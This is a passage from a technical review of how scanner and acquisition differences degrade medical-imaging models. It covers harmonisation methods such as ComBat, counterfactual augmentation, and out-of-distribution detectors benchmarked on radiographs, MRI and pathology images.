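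These methods rarely beat ordinary pooled training in fair comparisons. A comparison is fair only if researchers choose every method's settings without labels from the test hospital, since a developer would not have them in practice, and tune each method with equal effort. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which carefully tuned ordinary training had a better average result than the leading specialised methods, and a 2025 study in which an improved version of ordinary training did too. *DGSAM* (2025) lists results for recognising animals in photographs from unfamiliar camera traps. Ordinary training scored 46.1%, with an uncertainty of up to 4.4 points at a single location, and eight specialised methods scored between 45.5% and 47.7%.

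Much of this evidence comes from non-medical images, but *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and a related method clearly beat ordinary training on retinal photographs. The paper proposes its own extension of IRM, so the ordinary baseline may have been tuned less thoroughly. A developer with a limited budget will probably gain more from images taken on several makes of machine than from a special training method.

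### When the scanner predicts the diagnosis

Adding hospitals to the training data can do harm if their patients differ. Suppose a developer trains a network on 1,000 images from hospital A, a specialist centre where 900 patients have the disease, and 1,000 from hospital B, a screening centre where 100 do. If the hospitals use different scanners, the network can be right about 90% of these images just by recognising the scanner and labelling every image from A as diseased and every image from B as healthy. This is called shortcut learning, which means relying on a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with it. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pneumonia model that relies on markers left in the picture by the imaging device.

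A more realistic network combines the shortcut with the anatomy. In the training data, the odds of disease on hospital A's scanner are 9 to 1. Suppose an image from that scanner shows anatomy that is four times as common in healthy people as in sick ones. The best estimate from the training data is odds of 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, or a 69% probability of disease. If hospital A later takes on screening work and only half of its patients are sick, the correct odds for the same image are 1/4, or a 20% probability, but the network still gives 69%.

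In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) used simulated brain measurements from eight sites, in which only site differences linked the measurements to the diagnosis. A random forest still achieved between 75% and 83% balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on four such datasets. The cropping error in the liver-fibrosis audit created a similar shortcut, because the images missing the liver were mostly from patients with cirrhosis.

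Real collections have such imbalances too. *PANDA* (Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,021 people from ADNI, a large American study of Alzheimer's disease. ADNI had scanned 40.1% of the Alzheimer's patients at 1.5 tesla rather than 3 tesla, but only 21.3% of the healthy controls. These shares imply that 44% of the people scanned at 1.5 tesla had Alzheimer's, against 24% of those scanned at 3 tesla. A network trained on the scans gave more false positives among controls scanned at 1.5 tesla. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but the noisier images from weaker magnets could also explain it.

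Balanced sampling is the most direct remedy. In the two-hospital example, the developer can keep 100 sick and 100 healthy patients from each hospital, which removes the link between scanner and disease but discards 1,600 of the 2,000 images. The developer can instead count each healthy patient at hospital A and each sick patient at hospital B nine times in training. This keeps every image, but ten wrong labels among hospital A's 100 healthy patients then count as much as 90. Neither method works if a hospital supplied only sick patients, and both require a record of which scanner took each image.

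### Harmonising measurements with ComBat

Harmonisation removes the scanner difference from the data instead. The most widely used method, ComBat, comes from genetics and works on measurements extracted from images, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex or the texture of a tumour. *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping* (2026) gives its correction for a measurement y as

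y* = (y − α − xβ − γ)/δ + α + xβ

where α is the overall average, xβ is the expected effect of known characteristics such as age, γ is the amount the scanner adds, and δ is how much it stretches the values. The formula subtracts everything expected, rescales what remains, and puts the patient's part back. Reliable estimates of γ and δ take roughly 20 to 30 people per site, although 16 to 32 may be enough at a new site when a large reference site is available.

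ComBat assumes that any difference between sites not explained by x comes from the equipment. This assumption fails in the two-hospital example. Suppose a measurement is 10 in healthy people and 14 in sick ones, and hospital A's scanner adds 2. The average is 15.6 at hospital A and 10.4 at hospital B. The scanner accounts for 2 of the 5.2 gap and the difference in patients accounts for 3.2, but ComBat removes the whole gap if x doesn't include the diagnosis. It subtracts 2.6 from everyone at A and adds 2.6 to everyone at B. Across both hospitals, sick patients now average 13.7 and healthy ones 12.3, so the difference between them has shrunk from 4 to 1.4.

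Including the diagnosis in x solves this in the training data, but a hospital can't supply a new patient's diagnosis, because the model is supposed to find it. Researchers who supply it in their tests leak the answer to the model. Nieto and colleagues measured both effects with brain scans of healthy people. In the entangled condition, each site supplied a different age range, or nearly all the women came from one site. In the balanced condition, ages and sexes were spread evenly across sites.

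| Preparation | Age MAD, entangled | Age MAD, balanced | Sex AUROC, entangled | Sex AUROC, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 years | 6.31 years | 0.969 | 0.918 |
| ComBat, answer not supplied | 15.93 years | 6.04 years | 0.703 | 0.919 |
| ComBat, true answer supplied | 4.28 years | 6.15 years | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.12 years | 6.31 years | 0.968 | 0.921 |

With entangled data, ComBat removed so much age information that the model predicted about the same age for everyone. Supplying the true ages appeared to reduce the prediction error by two years, but no hospital could obtain this improvement. ComBat is safe with balanced data, but it made almost no difference there.

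PrettYharmonize, the team's own method, harmonises each new person's data several times, each time assuming a different answer, and a second model combines the resulting predictions. On the simulated data with only site effects, it brought balanced accuracy down to between 52% and 59%, close to chance. Its good age result needs more caution, because the method needs the site of each scan as input, and in the entangled condition the site alone narrows down the age.

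ComBat has other weaknesses when applied to patient data. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) notes that every version assumes clean data from the same underlying population at each site, which hospitals rarely have. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) found that mixing sick and healthy people can pull both groups' values towards those of the target site, and warns against using the method as a black box.

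### Scanner differences inside the learned features

Even without a misleading correlation, a network's features usually reveal the scanner. Researchers have studied this mostly in foundation models, large networks that developers train once on a huge collection of images. Other teams keep the weights fixed, use the network to turn each image into several hundred or more numbers, called features, and train only a small classifier on them. Sharma and Tapadiva used eleven models to extract features from images of white blood cells in four collections made with different equipment. A linear classifier identified the collection 99.7% of the time, against 25% by chance, and the type of cell only 89.1% of the time. They had balanced the cell types, so a different mix of cells can't explain the result.

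If a scanner added the same offset to every image's features, one could easily correct for it by estimating the offset and subtracting it. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, found something close to this in images of the same tissue from seven slide scanners. When they reduced the features of one large model to two dimensions, the scanners' point clouds had similar shapes and differed mostly in position. But a two-dimensional view can hide much of the difference between scanners. After studying how well the network's successive layers matched the same tissue across scanners, Filiot and colleagues concluded that correcting the final features could remove only part of the difference.

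Hou and Huang (2026) tested such corrections in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*. They used 480 tissue regions from 48 glass slides, each imaged on five scanners, and measured the distance between a region's features on a reference scanner and on the other four. The table shows how much of that distance three corrections removed for two networks. For the "new scanner" columns, they fitted the correction without any images from the new scanner.

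| Correction | Prost40M, known scanners | Prost40M, new scanner | DistillPath, known scanners | DistillPath, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract an average offset | 39% | 15% | 21% | 10% |
| Fitted linear formula | 48% | 29% | 18% | 12% |
| Estimate from other regions of the same slide | 39% | 26% | 21% | 16% |

More than half of the distance remained in every case, and the corrections were less effective on a new scanner. With Prost40M on a new scanner, the linear formula removed the most distance on average but made about 20% of the regions noticeably worse, compared with 3% for the same-slide method. Hou and Huang did not test whether any correction improves diagnosis.

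A study of stomach tissue suggests that removing more scanner information does not always help. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports that a classifier could identify a slide's hospital from its features 91% of the time. Subtracting each hospital's average feature reduced this to 71%, compared with 52% for always guessing the largest hospital. Two stronger corrections reduced it to below 60%, but the diagnostic model did slightly worse with them than with simple subtraction, which suggests that much of the hospital signal left after subtraction was harmless.

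Sharma and Tapadiva did measure an effect on accuracy. They found the three directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ in which the average features of the four collections differed most, and removed each image's features f along them:

f* = f − (f·u₁)u₁ − (f·u₂)u₂ − (f·u₃)u₃

They then retrained the classifier on the original collection. Its F1 didn't change on that collection but rose by an average of 0.063 on the others. The gain was 0.145 for a small general-purpose network, between 0.01 and 0.05 for the DinoBloom models, and about zero for another model. Since F1 on the other collections had ranged from 0.25 to 0.70, even the largest gain recovered only part of the loss. Sharma and Tapadiva present the projection as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a method for clinical use.

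For use on a new scanner, they tested a different correction, which rescales the features using the mean and standard deviation of unlabelled images from that scanner. It helped when the cell types were balanced but lowered F1 by 0.07 on the mixture in ordinary blood, where one type dominates. Score alignment fails for the same reason when the disease rate changes. Giving each predicted cell type equal weight in the averages largely avoided the drop in F1, with an average gain of 0.059.

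These results may not carry over to radiographs. A laboratory can scan the same glass slide on five machines and measure the offset, but researchers can't X-ray a child five times to do the same. Slide scanners also differ in optics, focus, compression and colour, which affect a whole slide in roughly the same way. Radiography software enhances edges and contrast by different amounts across an image and sometimes clips values, so a single offset is less likely to describe its effect. Finally, these experiments corrected the output of fixed, general-purpose networks, whereas many bone-age networks learn all their layers from hand radiographs.

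### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

Larger models help. In the study by Gao and colleagues, four pathology foundation models recognised dividing cells in images from unfamiliar slide scanners with F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.71 for a small convolutional network trained on the same labels.

The large models' advantage is hard to pass on to a model fast enough for routine use. Gao and colleagues trained the small network to imitate each large one, a process called distillation. This improved its AUROC on the new scanner but changed its F1 by no more than 0.013. Two adjustments using unlabelled images from the new scanner worked better. The first matched the small network's scores to those of the best large model, which it had been trained to imitate, and raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762. The second recalculated, for the new scanner, the averages that many convolutional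 networks store during training and use to normalise values between their layers. Adding this to the first adjustment brought F1 to 0.777. Retraining on the new scanner's unlabelled images reached 0.788.

Neither a larger model nor specialised training data guarantees robustness to changes in image acquisition. Sharma and Tapadiva tested fifteen pretrained models, all of which had an F1 of at least 0.98 on the original collection but lost between 34% and 72% of that score on images from elsewhere. The largest DinoBloom model ranked first on the original collection but tenth on the Metafer images. High accuracy on the original collection is therefore a poor guide to which model to choose for a new scanner.

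Further training can make such models less dependent on the scanner. Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Waiv, continued training ten pathology models and measured their robustness index. The index is higher when images with similar features share a tissue type rather than a hospital. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. In one of the models, Phikon-v2, features of lymph-node images had clustered by hospital, regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. After the extra training, they clustered by whether the tissue contained cancer instead, although none of the training images came from the five hospitals.

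The effect on practical tasks was smaller. Across 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a diagnostic model works on a new scanner. Researchers are still trying to raise the index with newer models. *HERO* (2026) presents a network that was trained on about 575,000 slides from three scanner types and has the highest index of the models it compares.

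There is less evidence for radiographs, and it is less encouraging. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared which chest radiographs 18 public models place close together. On average, two models shared fewer than one of an image's ten nearest neighbours. This overlap depended more on the source collection and the direction of the X-ray beam than on the medical findings. When two radiologists chose which of two radiographs was clinically more similar to a third, no model matched their choices significantly more often than chance. Diagnostic classifiers can still work well on these models' features, but using a pretrained model does not ensure that it places images with the same disease close together.

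### Generating images as another scanner would have made them

A program that could predict how a patient's scan would look on another scanner would let developers convert new images to the style a model was trained on, or train the model on both versions. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, took the first approach with brain MRI. Their program uses the technical settings stored in the image file to separate anatomy from contrast, then redraws the anatomy with the target scanner's contrast. They tested it on people who had been scanned at multiple sites. After conversion, a classifier identified the site 42% of the time instead of 79%, while the error in estimating a person's age from the scan barely changed, from 8.80 to 8.89 years.

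The conversion therefore removed scanner information without destroying information about age, but it didn't improve the estimates. In a separate test, the team trained a model to recognise Alzheimer's on Siemens scans and ran it on GE scans. Using the extracted anatomy instead of the raw images raised balanced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65, but the difference was not statistically significant. At several sites, a network outlined small brain lesions less accurately on images converted by two older programs than on the unconverted scans.

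Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, took the second approach with chest radiographs and mammograms. Contrastive learning trains a network without diagnoses. The developer makes two altered copies of each image, and training pulls the features of the two copies together while pushing those of different images apart. For each pair it minimises

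−log( e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ) )

where s is the similarity of the two copies' features, the sum runs over all the images compared, including the matching copy, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5, the matching copy has a similarity of 0.4 and the only other image has a similarity of 0.6, perhaps because it came from the same scanner. The loss is 0.91. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.18.

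Ordinary contrastive learning makes the copies with simple changes in contrast or position, which imitate another scanner poorly. Roschewitz and colleagues first trained a generative network to represent an image's scanner separately from its other features. They then changed only the scanner to generate a "counterfactual" version of each image, and paired it with the original so that training encouraged features that stay the same across scanners. The counterfactuals were fairly convincing, as a classifier attributed 94% of the chest radiographs and 77% of the mammograms to the intended scanner. The network also removed the text that one of the chest scanners printed on some of its images.

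The benefits were largest where labelled data were scarce. With 3,249 labelled chest radiographs, the AUROC for pneumonia rose by 0.025 on one scanner and 0.006 on the other. With roughly 560 to 1,120 labelled images, the AUROC for breast density rose by 0.04 to 0.06 on Vietnamese mammograms, which were not used in the initial training. With many labels, the differences mostly disappeared. Performance improved more on rare scanners than on common ones.

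Pairing the generated images seems to matter more than adding them. A classifier could identify the mammography scanner with 85% accuracy from ordinary contrastive features, 87% when the generated images were added without pairing, and 68% when they were paired. Because 68% is still far above chance, the features still depended partly on the scanner.

A generator can also confuse the effects of a scanner with signs of disease. If most sick patients were imaged on one scanner, making an image look as if it came from that scanner might add signs of disease. Pairing the original and altered images in training would then teach the network to ignore those signs. Abdelsamea and colleagues warn more generally that forcing features to be the same everywhere can suppress differences that matter for diagnosis. Larger generators are now available. De Sousa Ribeiro, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in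 *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers*, trained one with 1.3 billion weights on 1.2 million radiographs, and propose using it to diversify training data and test the robustness of diagnostic models.

Edits that look realistic can still cause large errors in a network's estimates. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-image-1, a general-purpose image generator from OpenAI, to make three edited versions of each of 200 hand radiographs. The generator was told to remove labels and markers while preserving all anatomical details. The mean absolute error of a group of bone-age networks rose from 6.26 months on the originals to 30.11 months on the edited images. Estimates from the edited images were 28.4 months too high on average.

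The generator had changed the hands themselves. Some edited images showed fused growth plates or bone centres that had appeared too early, both signs of an older child. The researchers had instructed the program to edit only the area outside the hand, but had marked the whole image as editable. Age estimates for the three versions of each hand also differed, with an average standard deviation of 8.8 months.

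A linear correction of the estimates removed the average overestimate but left a MAD of 19.55 months. The error would probably be larger on new images, because Matsuoka and colleagues fitted and tested the correction on the same ones. Correcting the output also cannot recover a growth plate that is missing from the image.

The study did not test harmonisation or counterfactual training, and a program built for medical images may preserve anatomy much better than a general-purpose one from 2025. But the usual check on such programs is whether a classifier identifies the converted image as coming from the target scanner. That check would not detect a growth plate fused by the conversion, so developers also need to compare the bones before and after.

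## How does a detector recognise an unfamiliar image, and what do benchmarks show?

Training on varied images reduces a model's dependence on the scanner but doesn't eliminate it, so a hospital also needs a way to notice images that the model may misread. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each image is, and staff can check the images that score above a threshold. Many detectors work on a finished model without changing its weights. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* that this suits hospitals because regulators may have approved one specific version of a model.

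### Scores from a classifier's output

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The simplest detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats the image as unfamiliar if it is low. Energy is a related score that also depends on how large the logits are:

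E = −log Σ e^(zⱼ)

A higher energy means a less familiar image. Suppose a fracture model produces logits of 4 and 1 for one radiograph and 1 and −2 for another. Both pairs differ by 3, so the largest probability is 0.95 for both images. The energies are −4.05 for the first image and −1.05 for the second, so the second counts as less familiar. Neither the largest probability nor the energy helps if an unfamiliar image produces large logits.

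### Distance from the training images

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features. If f is the new image's list of features, μ the average list for the training images and C their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, then

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ)

When the features are uncorrelated, this reduces to the sum of (fᵢ − μᵢ)²/sᵢ², where sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. If two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an image that differs from the average by 2 on only the first scores 4/4 = 1, while one that differs by 2 on only the second scores 4/0.25 = 16. A change in a feature that varied a lot during training therefore adds little to the score. This is usually sensible, but if the training images varied widely in brightness, a new image can be much too bright and still get a low score.

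### Disagreement, reconstruction and density

A developer can also train several copies of a network from different starting weights and measure how much their answers differ. If four bone-age networks give 118, 119, 121 and 122 months for one hand, the standard deviation is 1.6 months. If they give 96, 109, 131 and 144 months for another, the average is still 120 but the standard deviation is 18.7, which is a good reason to check the image. The method fails when all the copies make the same mistake, which is quite possible because they learned from the same images. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several copies by running one network repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random.

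Other detectors use a separate model of what the training images look like. A reconstruction model compresses an image and rebuilds it, and the score is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. A density model estimates how probable an image is. One type, the normalizing flow, converts the image or its features x through reversible steps into values z that follow a standard bell curve for the training data. The log-probability density of x is then

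log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

where the last term corrects for how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the values.

Both approaches have known weaknesses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that density models often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, and that reconstruction models can rebuild abnormal images faithfully. To illustrate the density problem, suppose each training image consists of 1,000 independent values from a standard bell curve. The density is highest for a blank image, where every value is zero, yet nearly all the training images lie about √1,000, or 32, units away from it. The blank image would therefore get a higher likelihood than any image the model had trained on.

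### What a bone-age model can use

A bone-age network usually outputs one number, the age in months, with no class probabilities. A prediction of 120 months looks the same whether the image was clear or nearly white.

| Method | What it needs | Usable if the model outputs only an age? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, energy | Logits for a set of classes | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features of the training images | Yes |
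| Disagreement | Several networks, or repeated runs of one | Yes |
| Reconstruction, density | A separate model of the images or features | Yes |

The original Mahalanobis detector averages the features of the training images in each class, then measures the distance from a new image's features to the nearest average. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (Dua, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the classes with clusters, using an algorithm to group training images with similar features. It then averages the results for different numbers of clusters, because no single number always worked best.

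### Two meanings of one measure

Benchmarks usually report a detector's AUROC, counting unfamiliar images as the positive cases. Many also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), but its definition varies. Lotfi and colleagues define it as the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Dua and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and count the unfamiliar images that also pass. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the share of familiar images that pass at 95%.

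The choice of definition can change the FPR95 a great deal. Suppose the scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar images, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images also flags 61% of the familiar ones, while a threshold that lets 95% of the familiar images pass misses 25% of the unfamiliar ones. The same detector on the same images has an FPR95 of 61% or 25% depending on the definition, so the figures are comparable only between papers that use the same one.

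### Brightness changes in hand radiographs

Dua and colleagues ran the test closest to bone-age practice. They trained a network to estimate age from the RSNA hand radiographs, with a MAD of about 9.6 months, and multiplied the brightness of the test images by factors from 0 to 6.5. The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating the altered images from the originals.

| Brightness factor | Mahalanobis with clusters | Disagreement among 10 networks | Monte Carlo dropout |
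|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1.4 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

When pixel values were multiplied by factors between 0.6 and 1.2, all three detectors did little better than chance. The Mahalanobis detector became reliable at a factor of about 2, which turns every grey value above 127 in an 8-bit image white. A radiographer would probably notice that change. Dropout did worse than chance on bright images because it relies on the network's predictions varying more on unfamiliar images, and they varied less on the bright images than on the originals.

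These AUROCs do not measure whether the network estimated age wrongly on the images the detector missed. If the network still estimated age correctly at a factor of 1.2, the detector missed no errors there. But the stress test of the 16Bit model showed that changes in brightness can alter bone-age estimates, so a developer can't assume that an undetected change is harmless.

Dua and colleagues also trained networks to classify the children's sex from the same radiographs, which let them compare detectors that need classes with those that don't. Averaged over all brightness levels, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.82 whether it used classes or clusters, while softmax probability and energy each had an AUROC of 0.68.

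### Rankings from everyday photographs do not carry over

Researchers developed most detectors on everyday photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 of them on 14 medical datasets covering three tasks: recognising dividing cells under the microscope, identifying instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and recognising Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The table shows five of the detectors. The first two results columns cover acquisition shift, and the last averages results for harder cases from all three tasks, such as different tumours or surgical instruments.

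| Detector | Cells, other slide scanners | Brain MRI, other sequence or scanner | Different content, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, features from many layers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| ViM | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, features from one late layer | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features extend in directions where the training images' features hardly varied. It came closest to working on both medical images and everyday photographs, with an average AUROC of 0.72 on the photographs. In general, though, feature-based detectors did better on medical images, and those based on class probabilities or logits did better on photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest this is because medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so their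 features form tighter groups, but they did not test this explanation.

A model can assign higher class probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. When the model for surgical videos labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average probability for that label was 79% in familiar videos and 94% in videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which contain different instruments. A detector that accepts images with high class probabilities would therefore have accepted the wrong labels more readily than the correct ones.

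The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector did so well mainly because it uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours and so to differences between scanners. It did much worse on a different tumour type imaged on the original scanner, but its sensitivity to the scanner is a strength for detecting acquisition shift. The detector sets the weight of each layer using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A hospital has no examples from a scanner it hasn't bought yet, so the near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice.

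Vision-language models, which match images with written descriptions, have not solved the problem. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that no detector was best for every kind of change. More detailed descriptions of the expected images raised the AUROC for detecting an unfamiliar type of retinal camera from 0.42 to 0.88. But when a microscopy model trained on many tissues received colon tissue instead of lung, more detailed descriptions lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38.

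### Why a change of tone is hard to detect

Lotfi and colleagues built a collection called MedOOD to compare many kinds of change to brain MRI. They trained a network to grade brain tumours and then fitted a normalizing flow to features from all five of its stages. Their detector had an overall AUROC of 0.85, against 0.81 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.47 for the largest softmax probability. The overall figure hides large differences between types of change:

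| Change | AUROC | Familiar scans flagged when 95% of changed scans are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Head movement | 1.00 | 0% |
| Added noise | 1.00 | 0% |
| Uneven brightness across the scan | 0.96 | 17% |
| CT instead of MRI | 0.99 | 4% |
| Gamma | 0.78 | 68% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 90% |

The gamma result is worse than it looks because the alteration was extreme. Lotfi and colleagues raised intensities to the power of about 4.5 or 0.22 (e^1.5 or e^−1.5). On an 8-bit scale, this would turn a mid-grey of 128 into 12 or 219. A software update that changed gamma to 0.9 or 1.1 would shift the same grey by fewer than 10 levels and would presumably be much harder to detect.

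The low AUROC for resolution may be less alarming. The prepared scans measured 240 × 240 × 155 points but were shrunk to 112 × 112 × 112 for the network, which removed much of the detail that distinguishes a sharp scan from a blurred one. A tumour model that never receives this detail may not be harmed when a scan lacks it. The scaphoid network, which depends on fine detail, lost 20 points of accuracy when the radiographs were too small. A detector for such a model would have to work at a higher resolution.

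*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why some changes in colour and brightness escape detection. The study compared 40 detectors on images with small foreign objects, such as ink marks and colour charts in photographs of skin. For objects that were hard to detect, detectors usually did better when the object resembled the part of the image that the model relies on for its diagnosis, although one would expect an object to be easier to detect the less it resembles anything in the training images.

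An experiment with chest radiographs isolates the cause well. Researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which is a bright area on a radiograph, and added squares covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was on average about 6% lower for very dark squares than for very bright ones. The researchers then darkened the heart in every training image and retrained the networks. The detector did better on dark squares, and its AUROC fell by about 4% for bright ones.

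On photographs of skin, where the relevant region is a reddish lesion, the average AUROC of feature-based detectors was 7.1 percentage points lower for objects of other colours than for reddish ones. For detectors based on the model's output, it was only 1.5 points lower. The missed objects could reduce the diagnostic model's accuracy, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 for black ink.

The division by sᵢ² in the Mahalanobis formula explains this. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in an object's colour tended to move the features in directions in which the training images already varied a lot, and the formula gives less weight to movement in those directions. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. Training with random colour changes did not reliably help, and strong changes lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5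 points.

These experiments used small objects, so applying the explanation to a change of tone across a whole radiograph is an inference. The explanation fits the results for hand radiographs, where moderate brightness changes were nearly undetectable. A mild change of tone can therefore go unflagged and still affect a diagnosis. In the scaphoid study, the weakest local contrast enhancement nearly doubled the number of missed fractures, but none of these benchmarks tested whether a detector would flag that enhancement.

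### A detector that recognises the X-ray machine

Detectors can do much better on radiographs if they examine fine texture directly. *AdverX-Ray* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that works separately from any diagnostic model. During training, an autoencoder produces artificial radiograph patches, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real patches taken on one machine. Some artificial patches are too smooth and others have exaggerated fine detail, so the discriminator learns how much fine detail is normal for that machine. To assess a new image, it scores 64 random patches, each 128 pixels square, and averages the results, which takes about 3 milliseconds.

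In one experiment, the team X-rayed a clock on a Philips system while varying the dose, the distance to the detector and the exposure mode. The discriminator separated these images from normal exposures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 for each change. GLOW, a normalizing flow that works on pixels, also did well, averaging 0.98.

The second experiment used chest radiographs of patients with COVID-19 from 29 models of X-ray machine. The team trained a separate detector on each of the five most common models and tested whether it could recognise images from the others.

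| Training machine | AdverX-Ray | Autoencoder | GLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Konica Minolta | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Philips | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| GMM | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

GLOW's score of 0.19 is an example of the density problem, because the model usually assigned higher probabilities to radiographs from other machines than to those from the Philips machine it was trained on. This failure could not have been predicted from its success with the clock. A detector that recognises changes in dose on one machine may therefore fail completely on images from another manufacturer's machine.

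AdverX-Ray's results are the best evidence that a detector can recognise acquisition shift in radiographs. Each detector trained on only a few hundred images, and one of the researchers works for Philips, so the results should be treated with some caution. The paper gives an average FPR95 of 19.7% without stating which images the 95% refers to. The larger limitation is that the team did not measure whether a diagnostic model made more errors on the images that AdverX-Ray flagged.

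### When the scanner settings change a survival prediction

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both how well detectors recognise unfamiliar scans and how much those scans harm a model's predictions. They used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer to train models that predict how long a patient will live, or live without the cancer returning. For each of four scanner settings, they trained on scans from the more common range and tested on 100 scans from that range and 100 from outside it. The C-index in the table is the share of comparable pairs of patients whose risks the model ranks correctly.

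| Setting | Familiar scans | Unfamiliar scans | C-index, overall survival | C-index, time without distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.98–1.17 mm | 0.81–0.97 mm | 0.72 to 0.67 | 0.71 to 0.68 |
| Exposure time | 1,000 ms | 1,831–2,289 ms | 0.73 to 0.69 | 0.89 to 0.59 |
| Slice thickness | 2 mm | 2.5 mm | 0.66 to 0.66 | 0.72 to 0.68 |
| Tube current | 300 | 305–490 | 0.74 to 0.68 | 0.76 to 0.65 |

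Performance fell in nearly every case, but the size of the largest losses is uncertain. The cancer spread to distant organs in only 293 of the 2,366 patients, so each test group of 100 probably included about 12 such patients. The hospital also didn't assign settings at random, so patients scanned with different settings may have differed in other ways.

Detectors designed for classifiers did poorly. For overall survival, the average AUROC was 0.50 for the largest softmax probability and 0.41 for energy. The survival model's logits describe risk over successive periods instead of confidence in a class. Most patients survive the early periods, so training pushes those logits towards large negative values. On unfamiliar scans, they tended to be closer to zero. Higher logits indicate familiarity under the energy formula, so it tends to rank unfamiliar scans as more familiar than familiar ones.

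Zhao and colleagues propose a score suited to survival models. It adds up the differences between the patient's predicted risk h(tᵢ) in each period and the average risk h̄(tᵢ) in the training data:

Σ [h(tᵢ) − h̄(tᵢ)]

Its average AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.59, depending on the outcome, which is better than the alternatives but far too low to rely on. The formula also wrongly flags patients who really are at high risk, even when the scan is familiar. An equivalent score for bone age would flag children with mature hands. The benchmark did not include the Mahalanobis distance or other detectors based purely on features, which might have done better.

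Its most useful finding is that the loss in C-index correlated only weakly (0.26) with how well the new score detected the shift, across the 16 combinations of setting and outcome. Some changes that did serious damage were hard to detect, while others were easy to detect but did little damage.

### Should the model cope with a new scanner, or should a detector reject its images?

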